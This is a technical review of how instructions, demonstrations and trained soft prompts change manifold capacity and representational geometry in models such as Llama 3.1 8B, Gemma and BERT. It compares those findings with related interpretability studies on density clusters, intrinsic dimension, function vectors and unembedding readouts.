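Kirsanov and colleagues describe the plots as a representative selection. They do not discuss how closely the replications match the main experiment in the layers affected, the size of the increases, or the roles of dimension, radius and correlation structure. Their written account of the geometry comes from running Llama on Claude's sentences, so it does not provide four separate confirmations that a lower dimension explains the rise in capacity.

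The details may well differ across models and datasets. If corresponding changes happen at the same relative depth, those at layers 8 and 12 of Llama would appear around layers 6 or 7 and 10 of Gemma. The public datasets also have different kinds of categories. Many TREC questions reveal the type of answer in their first word or two, since "Who" usually calls for a person, "Where" for a place and "How many" for a number. News about sport or business also contains many telltale words, whereas Claude was told not to name the emotion. The categories in the public datasets may therefore already be fairly separable in the early layers when the model reads the raw sentences, which would leave less room for a prompt to improve the separation.

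The public datasets have the advantage that Claude did not write them, but they are old enough that their texts, possibly with labels, may have been in the training data of both Llama and Gemma. TREC dates from the early 2000s and AG News from 2015. Newly generated sentences avoid this problem. Because the two kinds of data have different weaknesses, a result that held on both would be more convincing than one that held on either alone.

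The results from these two models are weak evidence about larger models or those trained to follow instructions. Both are base models, trained on next-token prediction but not yet tuned on instructions paired with suitable responses. Such tuning could well strengthen an instruction's effect on the sentence's own tokens, because it trains the model to process a text according to a stated task. The weak sentence-level effect is therefore the result least likely to carry over to the assistants that most people use. Researchers could test this conjecture by running the same prompts on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

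### Where each prompt acts

Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that an instruction mainly affects how the model gathers a sentence's features into the last token, while demonstrations also reorganise the features in the sentence itself. The instruction result fits this account well, because from layer 8 the last-token clouds are more separable than without a prompt, even though the sentence embeddings have hardly improved. This is probably because the last token collects different information from much the same sentence activations. Attention allows this because its weights depend on the last token's own activation, which can already contain information from the instruction.

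Demonstrations could raise last-token capacity in two ways. The sentence's tokens might supply features that are already better sorted by emotion, or the last token might gather information more effectively after attending to the earlier examples and their labels. The sentence embeddings peak around layer 12, where the last-token increase from matching demonstrations begins. This timing suggests a link but doesn't show that one change causes the other.

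We could separate the two routes by blocking attention from the test sentence to the demonstrations while leaving it open for the last token. If last-token capacity stayed as high as before, it would not require the improvement in the sentence embeddings. If it fell to the level reached with the instruction, the extra benefit of demonstrations would depend on that improvement. The original experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures capacity only under ordinary processing.

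Different capacity curves might also come from a single mechanism, if the same attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention within a layer) respond weakly to an instruction and strongly to examples. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) provides some support for this. It reports that how strongly certain heads activate can explain differences in behaviour between prompts, and that some failures come from competing task representations that dilute the signal of the intended one. The evidence from capacity curves supports distinct patterns of change across layers and token positions, which is a weaker claim than Kirsanov and colleagues' claim of distinct mechanisms.

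### Testing the effect on answers

The experiment does not show whether the changes in geometry affect the model's answers. A prompt may change both capacity and accuracy without one causing the other. Testing for an effect requires altering the activations and seeing whether the answers change. One way is to extract a vector that represents the task and insert it into the model when the prompt contains neither instructions nor demonstrations. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) uses this method with vectors extracted from both kinds of prompt.

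Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested whether changing a model's activations would change its answer. They gave the model the same texts or images under two instructions, such as one about topic and one about emotion, and fitted a map from the last-token activations under the first instruction to those under the second. They then ran the model on new inputs with the first instruction, but replaced the last token's activation at one layer with its mapped version before letting the model continue. If the output moved towards what the second instruction asked for, the replacement had affected the answer.

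They tried this with six models, including an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, and with maps of increasing flexibility. The simplest map moved every activation by the same vector. The next also rotated all the activations together and rescaled them uniformly. These two maps accounted for much of the change between prompts and made the answers more like those under the second instruction. But only an affine map, which can also stretch some directions and shrink others, brought the model close to the second prompt's arrangement of categories, and it improved the answers further.

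Given this result, much of what an instruction does to the activations may barely change capacity, even when it affects the answers. Rotating or uniformly rescaling all the clouds together leaves capacity unchanged, and moving them all by the same vector affects it only through their position relative to the origin. Stretching the clouds along one axis, however, can change capacity. For example, two classes in a plane with opposite labels and no spread, whose centres lie 20° above and 20° below the horizontal axis, have a capacity of 1.57 by the two-class formula. Stretching the vertical axis by a factor of 2.75 moves the centres to 45° above and below, and capacity rises to 2.

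The stretch adds no information, because we can undo it exactly. The classes were already separable in the plane, but before the stretch a random projection was less likely to preserve the direction in which they differed. A prompt could likewise raise the capacity of the emotions by enlarging differences that the last token's representation already contained when the model read the raw sentence. From a rise in capacity alone, we can't tell whether the prompt enlarged these differences or added new information about the emotion.

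Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared instructions with one another and did not test demonstrations, so their results cannot confirm the account of where demonstrations act, but their procedure could be used to test it. One could run the model with the instruction, replace the last-token activation with the one the same sentence produces after 40 demonstrations, and repeat this at each layer. A change in the answer would show that the substituted activation matters, but not that its greater separability caused the change. Showing that would require a replacement that changes capacity while leaving other properties, such as the average activation, unchanged.

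## Prompts for a different task and trained soft prompts

Each sentence in the emotion dataset also has a topic label and an intent label. Kirsanov and colleagues used these labels to test whether prompting Llama 3.1 8B for one task changes how separable another task's categories are. In another experiment, they replaced the written prompts with trained vectors.

### Nine pairs of prompts and categories

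The researchers prepared an instruction and demonstrations for each of the three tasks. Under each kind of prompt, they computed the capacity of the emotion, topic and intent categories, which gives nine pairs of task and categories. The prompt matches the categories in three pairs, such as an emotion prompt with emotion categories (Joy, Fear and so on), but not in the other six, such as a topic prompt with emotion categories. They divided each capacity by the value for the same categories when the model reads the raw sentence, so a result of 1 means the prompt made no difference.

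Each prompt produces one set of 500 activations per layer, and the three sets of labels group the same points differently. Each set has five categories of 100 sentences, so shuffling the labels would give the same chance level for all three. If a prompt raises the chance level by adding a common component to every activation, this should affect matching and mismatched categories about equally. Every task prompt and every set of categories also appears in one matching pair and two mismatched ones, so the gap between the matching and mismatched averages can't arise just because one prompt is more effective overall or one set of categories is easier.

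### Unrelated examples and the sentence embeddings

Demonstrations of a mismatched task also raised capacity in the middle layers of the sentence embeddings. The increase followed a similar pattern across the layers to the one with matching demonstrations, but was smaller. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that varied examples of the same kind of text enhance the sentence's features in general, including features that the demonstrated task doesn't need. A higher chance level could account for part of this increase.

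The gap between matching and mismatched demonstrations is more puzzling. An emotion demonstration and a topic demonstration can contain the same sentence and differ only in the word after "Category:". Yet replacing the emotion words with letters, or shuffling them, hardly affected the sentence embeddings. The two findings are compatible if the grouping of examples matters more than the label words. All joyful examples still share a label when the emotion words are shuffled or replaced with letters, but not when the labels are topics. Giving each example a random label would test this.

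Coverage of the emotions may contribute to the gap when there are few examples. Five emotion demonstrations include one of each emotion, but the emotions in five topic demonstrations are random, so only 3.4 of the five appear on average. With 40 examples, all five are almost certain to appear, so coverage can't explain a gap that persists there.

### Late layers of the last token

At the last token, where matching demonstrations raised capacity from layer 12 onwards, unrelated ones raised it in earlier layers, though by less. In later layers their effect reversed, and capacity fell as the number of examples grew. (Capacity can fall in this way and still be above the raw-sentence level, in which case the unrelated categories would be no worse off than without a prompt.)

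Kirsanov and colleagues suggest that this is a trade-off. On their account, the middle layers emphasise features for several tasks, and as the model prepares its answer, it discards the irrelevant features to make the relevant categories more separable.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte found a similar reorganisation in late layers using other measures. One was the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own category with its distance to the nearest other category. Across three language models and three that also take images, instructions moved the last-token activations towards the grouping the task required. The difference between two prompts was tiny in early layers and grew almost steadily with depth. This supports a gap between matching and mismatched categories in late layers, but comparing one instruction with another can't show whether the mismatched categories lost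 any separability relative to the raw sentence.

### Why dimension does not explain the difference

Adding demonstrations lowered the dimension of the individual clouds for both matching and mismatched categories. A lower dimension normally favours higher capacity, so it can't by itself explain why capacity rose in one case and fell in the other. Centre-axes correlations, which compare a cloud's directions of variation with the direction of its centre, differed between the two cases and followed the trend in capacity. Kirsanov and colleagues therefore attribute the late difference to how the clouds are arranged. They give the same explanation, more tentatively, for the gap in the sentence embeddings.

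The participation ratio can mislead in an argument by elimination like this one. Suppose each topic cloud varies equally in 50 directions, with a variance of 1 in each. An emotion prompt now pushes the five emotions apart along four new directions. Every topic includes sentences of all five emotions, so this adds variation within each topic cloud. If the variance along each new direction reaches 10, the participation ratio is

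$$\frac{(50 + 4\cdot 10)^2}{50 + 4\cdot 10^2} = \frac{8100}{450} = 18 ,$$

down from 50, although nothing has made the topics easier to separate. The lower dimension of the mismatched clouds could therefore be a by-product of the model's separating the matching ones. The topic clouds' radius would grow in this example, but the written account cites only dimension.

The centre-axes correlations are more direct evidence, but they are hard to interpret. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) say in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* that the GLUE version of this measure relates to capacity in a more complex way than radius or dimension does. Even a close match between the two curves doesn't show that the correlations caused the change.

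### Training a soft prompt

Kirsanov and colleagues trained soft prompts of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 vectors for each of the three tasks. Each vector has 4,096 dimensions, like Llama's token embeddings, and the vectors go in front of the embedded text. Before training, every vector was a copy of the embedding of the word "Category".

1. Put the current vectors in front of each of 16 training sentences and run the model.
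2. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is 0 when that probability is 1.
3. Trace the loss back through all the layers to find how a small change in each number of the soft prompt would affect it.
4. Adjust the soft prompt to reduce the loss, leaving the model's own parameters as they are.

With 500 training sentences, 30 passes through the data amount to roughly 950 adjustments. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment, started at 0.0003 and fell by 10% after each pass. A prompt of five vectors has 20,480 adjustable numbers, while the frozen model has about 8 billion fixed ones. The researchers examined the activations at 50 points during training, spaced more closely near the start.

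The soft prompts consistently gave higher accuracy than demonstrations, and their length made no significant difference. However, they were trained on 500 labelled sentences, while the longest demonstration prompt contained 40.

### No early peak

In the sentence embeddings, the soft prompts mostly affected later layers and did not produce the peak around layer 12 that demonstrations did. In those later layers, prompts trained for one task lowered the capacity of the categories for the other tasks. With demonstrations, Kirsanov and colleagues had seen this drop only at the last token.

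At the last token, the capacity of the matching categories rose substantially in later layers as training went on. It ended higher than with the instruction but lower than with demonstrations, and the increase began at a later layer than with either. For the other tasks, capacity fell sharply, more than with demonstrations. The researchers again attribute the difference between matching and mismatched categories mainly to the relative alignment of the clouds. Their plots use a five-vector prompt as representative because the effects were similar at every prompt length.

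The missing peak may partly be a matter of length. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a learned vector $s$ can do within one attention layer. If $o_i$ is an attention head's original output at position $i$, and the head now gives a share $a_i$ of its attention to $s$, the new output is

$$o_i' = a_i\,W_V s + (1-a_i)\,o_i ,$$

where $W_V$ is the head's fixed value matrix. The vector draws attention away from the text but leaves the relative attention among the text's own tokens unchanged. It adds a contribution in a fixed direction, and several vectors add contributions in at most as many directions as there are vectors. Later layers can turn this simple change into a more complicated one.

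The same limits apply to ordinary prompts, so they alone don't distinguish soft prompts from demonstrations. But five vectors provide at most five directions, while 40 demonstrations contain about a thousand tokens. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes that learned prefixes (vectors inserted at every layer) leave attention patterns largely unchanged. In its experiments, the patterns changed considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more. The two accounts may be compatible, since Petrov and colleagues' result allows a prefix to alter relative attention in the following layers. Either way, a short prompt could influence the sentence's tokens too little to produce the peak. Comparing the 20-vector prompt with a single demonstration, which is about as long, would largely remove the difference in length.

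Length is probably only part of the explanation. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) examines a soft prompt of 256 vectors, trained to make a 20-billion-parameter model imitate a stronger one on mathematics. Even this long prompt acted mainly through the response tokens, which attended to it directly, and had less effect on how the model processed the question. If Llama behaves the same way, its last token can get the necessary information directly from the soft prompt, and the sentence's activations can stay mostly unchanged.

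The training objective is another reason to expect this. The loss depends only on the model's prediction after "Category:", so training does not directly push the adjustments to make the sentence's own tokens more separable. Petrov and colleagues also showed that a learned prefix can improve accuracy just by selecting a skill the model already has. They trained a small transformer on four tasks, including sorting numbers in ascending and descending order, without indicating which one to perform. It produced the right output for each task about a quarter of the time. A learned prefix of length one raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. When they trained a model only on ascending order, no such prefix could make it sort in descending order.

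A soft prompt for emotions might likewise select information that Llama already extracts from the raw sentence. This would fit a late rise in capacity without an early peak, but it wouldn't explain why capacity for other tasks falls in the sentence's own tokens. The soft prompt may push every token towards predicting an emotion word, since the training doesn't penalise bad predictions within the sentence. Applying the unembedding layer to those tokens would show whether this happens.

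### A trade-off or a change of answer

The activation space has enough room to keep all three sets of categories highly separable at once, although the word "trade-off" suggests otherwise. Suppose each activation were the sum of one vector for the emotion, one for the topic and one for the intent. The 125 possible sums span at most 13 dimensions, so N* would be at most 13 and each set of categories would have a capacity of at least 0.38, about 19 times the chance level. Dropping topic and intent could raise the capacity of the emotions further, up to 2 if the five emotion vectors were perpendicular. Real activations contain much more variation than this, but separating the emotions well doesn't require losing the topics.

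Soft prompts reduced capacity for unrelated tasks more than demonstrations did, but increased it less for the matching task. This also fits poorly with a simple trade-off between tasks, in which we would expect the larger loss to go with the larger gain.

A simpler explanation is that the answer comes to dominate the last token's activations. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, studied seven models, including Llama 3 8B, usually prompting them with eight demonstrations. They found that separability rises in early layers, and then the activations increasingly line up with the label words' unembedding directions. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) replicated this order on three datasets, including AG News and TREC.

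However, a stronger answer would not by itself make the topics much harder to separate. The five label directions span at most five dimensions, and a topic classifier can give them zero weight, so they can raise N* for the topics by at most five above its value with those directions removed, however far apart the answers move. If that value were 100, capacity would fall only from 0.050 to 0.048. The same directions could greatly raise the capacity of the emotions. A dominant answer therefore easily explains the gain for matching categories, but it would explain a sharp loss for the others only if their N* was already very small or they had depended on the label directions.

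The last token's activation determines scores for the whole vocabulary, not just a choice among five words, so it may also reflect whether "grief" or "regret" would suit a particular sad sentence. Such variation could extend over many directions and obscure the differences between topics. The model might also actively remove those differences. Yang and colleagues found that, in most layers after the transition, directions related to the labels persisted while unrelated ones dropped out. When they kept only the ten strongest directions of variation and read the answers directly from such layers, accuracy improved by more than 10% in some cases. This is the best support for the idea that discarding irrelevant features helps. But in the last few layers of their models the pattern reversed and unrelated content returned, whereas Kirsanov and colleagues report the loss in the final layers too.

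Another explanation is that the baseline may favor topics. The bare template doesn't specify the categories, so the model may already prepare a topic, such as "Health", as its answer to the raw sentence. An emotion prompt would replace that answer and remove the advantage. Topic capacity should then fall more than intent capacity, because an intent such as "Sarcastic" is a much less likely continuation. This difference could appear in the individual mismatched pairs, but averaging all six would hide it.

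A fall in capacity also doesn't prove that the model has discarded the information. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that, on a task with true-or-false intermediate results, linear probe accuracy declined much more slowly than capacity after both had peaked. Training linear probes for topic on last-token activations from late layers under an emotion prompt would show how much topic information remains.

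One could test whether the loss of capacity depends on a gain for other categories by asking the model a question with the same answer for every sentence, such as which language it is in. The model would then have no categories to separate. If the capacities for emotion, topic and intent still fell in the late layers, the fall could not be a result of separating the categories relevant to the prompt.

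## What other studies of language model representations find

### Masked and visible words in BERT

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou et al., 2020) reported the first capacity measurements in language models, five years before the prompting experiments. It studied BERT, three models derived from it, and the first GPT. BERT has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, and it is trained to predict words hidden behind a mask symbol from the words on both sides.

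The points in this study are single words in context, whereas Kirsanov and colleagues used sentences. In one grouping, each category was one of the 80 most frequent words in a corpus of annotated English, with 50 occurrences per word. Other groupings used 33 parts of speech, 61 semantic tags, the types of named entity (such as person or organisation), and the depth of a word in the grammatical tree of its sentence. The older theory is better justified with so many categories than with five emotions. The researchers also checked the theory's values for BERT by projecting the data onto random subspaces, and the two estimates agreed closely.

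They measured every grouping twice, once with the word in the input and once with the mask symbol in its place. Capacity changed from the early to the late layers of BERT as follows.

| Categories | Word masked | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| Individual words | rises | falls steeply, by about 0.6 |
| Parts of speech | rises | falls |
| Semantic tags | rises | falls by about 0.06 |
| Named entities | rises | changes little |
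| Depth in the tree | falls | changes little |

(One sentence in the supplement has the masked and visible results for individual words the wrong way round, but the rest of the paper is consistent.)

When the word is visible, all 50 occurrences of "market" enter the model as the same word vector and differ only in their position in the sentence. Each cloud therefore starts out almost as a single point and can only spread as the occurrences take on meaning from their context. When the word is masked, the vector that replaces it contains no information about it, and the categories can separate only as attention brings in information from the neighbouring words. The closing "Category:" in Kirsanov and colleagues' prompts is also identical for every input, and capacity there likewise rises as information arrives from the rest of the prompt. But BERT received no prompt, so its results can't show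 the effect of an instruction or an example.

For most of the masked categories, the clouds' radius, their dimension and the correlation between their centres all fell, which tends to raise capacity. With visible words the trends mostly reversed, except for named entities, whose radius shrank while their dimension and centre correlation grew, and whose capacity stayed about the same. The prompting study did not measure the correlation between centres, and this omission matters more because the correlation clearly changed from layer to layer in BERT.

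Tree depth may behave differently because it is a number. If the clouds for depths 0 to 21 lay in order along a line, a single weighted sum could give the depth of any word. But a random dichotomy might put depths 3, 5 and 6 on one side and 4 and 7 on the other, and no hyperplane could separate those two groups. Mamou and colleagues suggest that a measure based on regression would suit such categories better.

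### The same activations, opposite trends

Earlier researchers had trained probes on visible words and found that the probes' accuracy for parts of speech rose with depth, whereas capacity fell. Mamou and colleagues reproduced both results on the same model. The accuracy of their linear classifiers rose from layer to layer when they trained them on 80% of the data but fell, as capacity did, when they used only 10%.

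They attribute this to two simultaneous changes. Overall, the clouds for nouns, verbs and so on spread out and become harder to separate, but the noun and verb uses of a single word such as "cut" move apart. A classifier can learn many of these word-by-word distinctions only if it has enough training examples. To support this explanation, the researchers picked 25 words that each occur as at least three parts of speech. For these words alone, the capacity of the part-of-speech categories rose with depth, most strongly in the middle layers.

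Two measures of linear separability can therefore move in opposite directions and both be correct. We should expect at least as much disagreement between capacity and measures that don't use hyperplanes.

The study also measured capacity while BERT was being fine-tuned to label parts of speech, which adjusts the model's own parameters. Over 50 updates, capacity with visible words rose from 0.09 to 0.24, and the F1 score (a measure of labelling accuracy between 0 and 1) rose from 0.04 to 0.87. The correlation between them was 0.93, but it is based on five checkpoints of one training run, and any two quantities that improve with training would correlate over such a run. The first checkpoint is more informative. Capacity was already about twice the chance level of 0.04 while the F1 score was close to zero, probably because the new output layer had hardly been trained.

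SueYeon Chung, who helped develop the theory, is a co-author of the BERT study, the prompting study and the 2026 study of reasoning, *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than replication by an outside group would be. The comparisons of prompting methods by other groups, described below, use different measures, so they can support or undermine the general findings but can't confirm particular capacity values.

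### Examples and the early layers

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) makes one such comparison, using models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. The models answered 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 school and university subjects, with a letter from A to D. The study compared prompts containing zero, one, two or five examples with a fine-tuned model that was about as accurate as the model given five examples.

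At each layer they looked for density peaks, which are regions where the last-token activations crowd together.

1. Estimate how many dimensions the activations locally occupy.
2. Estimate the density around each activation from the distance to its 16th-nearest neighbour.
3. Find the points where density is highest and assign the other points to the peaks around them.
4. Merge two peaks if the density in the dip between them is not significantly lower than at the top.

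Doimo and colleagues found the clusters without using labels, then compared them with the subjects and with the answers. They measured each match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when the match is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

In the first few layers of Llama 3 8B, the index of how well clusters matched subjects reached 0.82 with five examples but stayed below 0.27 without examples. With five examples, 75 of the 77 clusters in layer 4 had more than 80% of their questions from one subject, and related subjects such as statistics and computer science were close together. Around the middle of the network, the number of clusters dropped from 60–70 to 10–20. Fine-tuning mostly changed the later layers.

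This fits two of the capacity results. Examples reorganised the activations well before the model produced its answer, while training aimed at the answer took effect in late layers, as soft prompts did. The subjects also resemble the unrelated categories in Kirsanov and colleagues' experiment, because the model has to answer with a letter, not name the subject. In both studies, examples made such categories more distinct at the last token in earlier layers, but the effect faded or reversed in later layers.

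The early clusters may simply reflect the examples in the prompts, though. Doimo and colleagues took their examples from a set with five per subject. Each question seems to have followed examples from its own subject, so all the astronomy questions would have come after the same five astronomy examples. Their last tokens would then have attended to largely the same text, which alone could make their representations similar by layer 4, however the model processed the questions themselves. Kirsanov and colleagues placed the same examples before every test sentence, so the examples could not indicate a sentence's emotion.

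Density peaks and capacity also measure different properties, as Doimo and colleagues acknowledge. If a ball is filled evenly with points and one half is labeled +1 and the other −1, a plane separates the halves perfectly, but the ball has only one density peak, so the adjusted Rand index is 0. If four tight clusters sit at the corners of a square and each pair of opposite corners has its own label, every cluster is pure and the index is 0.5, but no straight line separates the labels. The disappearance of subject clusters in the middle layers of Llama therefore doesn't show that the subjects became linearly inseparable there, since the space between the clusters may have filled with points.

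### Whether examples raise or lower dimension

Kirsanov and colleagues reported that demonstrations lowered the dimension of the emotion clouds. Janapati and Ji (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, report what looks like the opposite. They measured the intrinsic dimension of last-token activations, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe a point's position among its neighbours. They tested four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 inputs from each of eight datasets, including AG News and MMLU.

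Their estimate uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The number of points within a small distance r grows as $r^d$ in d dimensions, so the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ follows a known distribution, and

$$d = -\frac{\log\left(1-F(\mu)\right)}{\log \mu},$$

where F(μ) is the fraction of points with a ratio of at most μ. On a line, the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first for half the points. In 20 dimensions the middle value of the ratio is only $2^{1/20}$, or about 1.035.

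Averaged over layers, models and datasets, the intrinsic dimension was 4.8 higher with one example than with none, 11 higher with two, and 13 higher with five or ten. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised it by only 0.6. In separate experiments with up to 20 examples, it levelled off or declined after about five to ten. In five of six cases, accuracy was at or near its highest where the intrinsic dimension peaked.

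Doimo and colleagues had found a different order in Llama 3 8B, where intrinsic dimension peaked at about 14 without examples, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. Both studies used MMLU and the last token, so the disagreement must have some other cause.

- Doimo and colleagues compared distances to the 16th and 32nd neighbours, which makes the estimate less sensitive to small, noise-like differences between close neighbours.
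- The fine-tuned models differed in their training. Janapati and Ji trained for four passes through the data in this comparison, and in their longer runs dimension generally went on rising.
- Janapati and Ji drew new random examples for every input, so two inputs on the same topic usually came after different text.

The last difference seems to me the most important explanation for the large rise, because varying the context adds variation to the activations that is unrelated to the inputs.

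Variety in the examples would also explain the plateau, since the choice of examples matters less when there are many. Janapati and Ji tested the opposite concern, that reusing examples made the activations artificially similar, and the plateau remained when no example appeared in more than one prompt. Giving every input the same examples would show how much of the rise is due to variety.

Kirsanov and colleagues used the same examples for every sentence and measured each category separately, so their lower dimension doesn't contradict the higher one here. The two dimensions are also different quantities. A closed curve that winds through 20 perpendicular directions and varies equally in each has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a point on it can only move forwards or backwards, but a participation ratio of 20. Because a hyperplane is flat, the participation ratio is usually the better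 guide to how hard such a cloud of points is to separate. A rise in intrinsic dimension alone is weak evidence about capacity.

### Similar accuracy by different routes

On MMLU, Janapati and Ji's fine-tuned models answered 54% of the questions correctly on average, against 53% for the original models given ten examples, but the two groups' intrinsic dimensions were far apart. This supports the point that models with similar accuracy can have very different activations. The results also show that dimension is a poor guide to accuracy, because fine-tuning gave the best accuracy on all eight datasets but barely changed dimension from its value in the original models without examples.

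The late layers in Doimo and colleagues' study show a similar contrast. In the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, large clusters formed around the four answer letters, and their match with the correct answers reached about 0.25. With five examples in the prompt, the match stayed below 0.05, although accuracy was similar. The contrast largely vanished in the larger and more accurate Llama 3 70B, where the match was between 0.35 and 0.40 with examples and about 0.45 after fine-tuning. The differences in capacity between prompts were measured in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and they may also shrink in larger models.

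Unlike these studies, one by Davidson and colleagues compares examples with instructions, by identifying which attention heads carry information about the task. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with several other models, on about 50 simple tasks such as naming the capital of a country. For each task they extracted a function vector, a single vector that can make the model perform the task when added to its activations.

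1. Run the model on prompts that specify the task and that it answers correctly, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on uninformative prompts, such as examples with shuffled labels.
3. In those runs, replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Take the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks and add up their averages for the task in question.

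The uninformative prompts for instructions contained improbable-looking but equally likely strings of tokens, passages of ordinary text, or instructions for other tasks. The researchers added the vector about a third of the way through the network. In the best models, vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts without a task description.

The 20 attention heads found with examples and the 20 found with instructions had only 4 in common in each version of Llama 3.1 8B, and 7 in each version of Llama 3.2 3B. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average. The overlap is small but well above chance, which fits Davidson and colleagues' description of partly overlapping mechanisms. The shared heads tended to be in later layers, where the two kinds of prompt also produced more similar outputs.

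Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, as we would expect if they contained different information. But adding the same vector twice did about as well in some cases, so part of the benefit came from adding a larger vector. The two sets of heads were not interchangeable. A vector built from the instruction heads' outputs during demonstrations usually lost less accuracy than one built from the demonstration heads' outputs during instructions. The instruction heads therefore seem to play a minor part in learning from examples too, but there is less evidence that the demonstration heads help with following instructions.

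This is the closest outside support for Kirsanov and colleagues' claim that the two kinds of prompt use distinct mechanisms, and it includes the model they studied. It also comes from interventions, which their experiment lacked. But a function vector averages over inputs, which removes the differences between a joyful sentence and a fearful one, and capacity depends on those differences. Adding the same vector to every activation only shifts the categories' clouds of activations together, so any effect on separability beyond that of the shift has to arise in later layers.

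Such a common shift can still strongly affect behaviour. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that it accounted for the largest share of the difference between two instructions, which may be why adding a single vector can change behaviour.

Function vectors also provide no test of the claim about where examples act, because Davidson and colleagues took every head's output at the last token. Their results don't cover the sentence's own tokens, where demonstrations raised capacity and the instruction did not.

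Their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models is relevant to how far the capacity results generalise. Instruction vectors worked much better in the tuned models, and in the base Llama 3.1 8B they had little effect at the standard depth. In base models, the heads found only with instructions were on average several layers deeper than those found only with examples, but after tuning the average depths were almost the same. Kirsanov and colleagues studied only base models, so the layers at which an instruction changes capacity could well differ in tuned ones.

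### Other ways of measuring separation

Yang and colleagues disagree more directly with the capacity results. They report that examples improved accuracy mainly through alignment with the unembedding layer and did little for separability, whereas Kirsanov and colleagues found a clear rise in capacity at the last token. The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues define separability as the accuracy of a trained classifier on new inputs. If the classifier is already right 95% of the time without examples, it has little room to improve, but the number of dimensions needed to separate the categories could still fall from 100 to 50, which would double capacity.

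Cheng and Kriegeskorte avoided trained classifiers by working with distances. Besides using the silhouette score, they compared the distances between all pairs of inputs with those expected if only the requested category mattered. In one task, images with similar numbers of people should lie close together. The match with the requested categories also improved with depth by this measure. Unlike capacity, pairwise distances can also capture graded categories, such as counts, without penalizing their order.

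*Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) uses separability to find the layer where different solutions to the same problem are easiest to tell apart. The model Qwen3-8B wrote 512 responses to each problem in the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24. For every layer, the researchers computed the silhouette score and the average and smallest distances between the mean activations of different solutions. They chose layer 32, where the solutions were far apart and well clustered.

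Activations often grow longer as they pass through a network, and doubling the length of every activation would double both distances. Raw distances therefore tend to favour late layers. Neither the silhouette score, which is a ratio of distances, nor capacity has this problem. Computing capacity on the same responses would show whether layer 32 is also where the solutions can be separated in the fewest dimensions.

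## Separable categories and wrong answers

Prompts that make the emotion categories more separable do not always make Llama 3.1 8B better at naming them. Kirsanov and colleagues found several cases of high manifold capacity but low accuracy, which they attribute to the unembedding layer, the model's final map from activations to words. They did not measure how well that layer fits the activations, but other researchers have compared the layer with readouts fitted to the same activations.

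### Few examples and unlucky examples

The prompts rank differently by accuracy than by last-token capacity. With two to five demonstrations, capacity was higher than with the instruction, but accuracy was lower. With more demonstrations, accuracy also rose above the instruction's, then soon levelled off. Soft prompts gave higher accuracy than demonstrations but lower capacity.

With very few examples, accuracy may fall short partly because the model hasn't seen every label. If it only repeated labels it had seen, two examples would let it get at most 40% of the test sentences right, however well it separated the categories.

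This can't explain the results with five examples, one per emotion. When Kirsanov and colleagues varied which five example sentences they used, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, but capacity at the final layer hardly changed. Even the least accurate runs had clearly higher capacity than the instruction. The five worst runs also had nearly the same capacity as the five best at every layer, so the examples that led to low accuracy did not make the clouds harder to separate.

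### Shuffled labels and letters

The researchers also changed the labels in the demonstrations. In one version they shuffled the emotion words consistently, so that all joyful examples might have the label Anger. In another they replaced the words with letters.

| Labels in the examples | Last-token capacity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True emotion words | high | good with more than five examples |
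| Shuffled emotion words | about the same | low |
| Letters | much lower | needs more examples to improve |

The labels made little difference to the sentence embeddings, so the contrast arises at the last token. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that when the labels are shuffled words, the representation is intact and the errors come from the readout, but when the labels are letters, the representation itself is worse.

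Capacity doesn't depend on the categories' names, because each dichotomy only separates one category's cloud from the rest. The similar capacity with shuffled words therefore shows that the misleading labels left the clouds about as separable, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the new names.

Llama seems to have learned the shuffled labels only partly, since its accuracy was low whether the researchers scored its answers against the shuffled labels or the original ones. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) had concluded that models perform a task without relying on how the examples pair inputs with labels. It reports that models could keep up to 95% of the gain from demonstrations when given only the inputs or only the set of labels, in the right format. If Llama had not relied on the pairing, it should have kept calling joyful sentences Joy. The result fits better with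 *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023), which found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the examples but that models have difficulty overriding preferences acquired in training.

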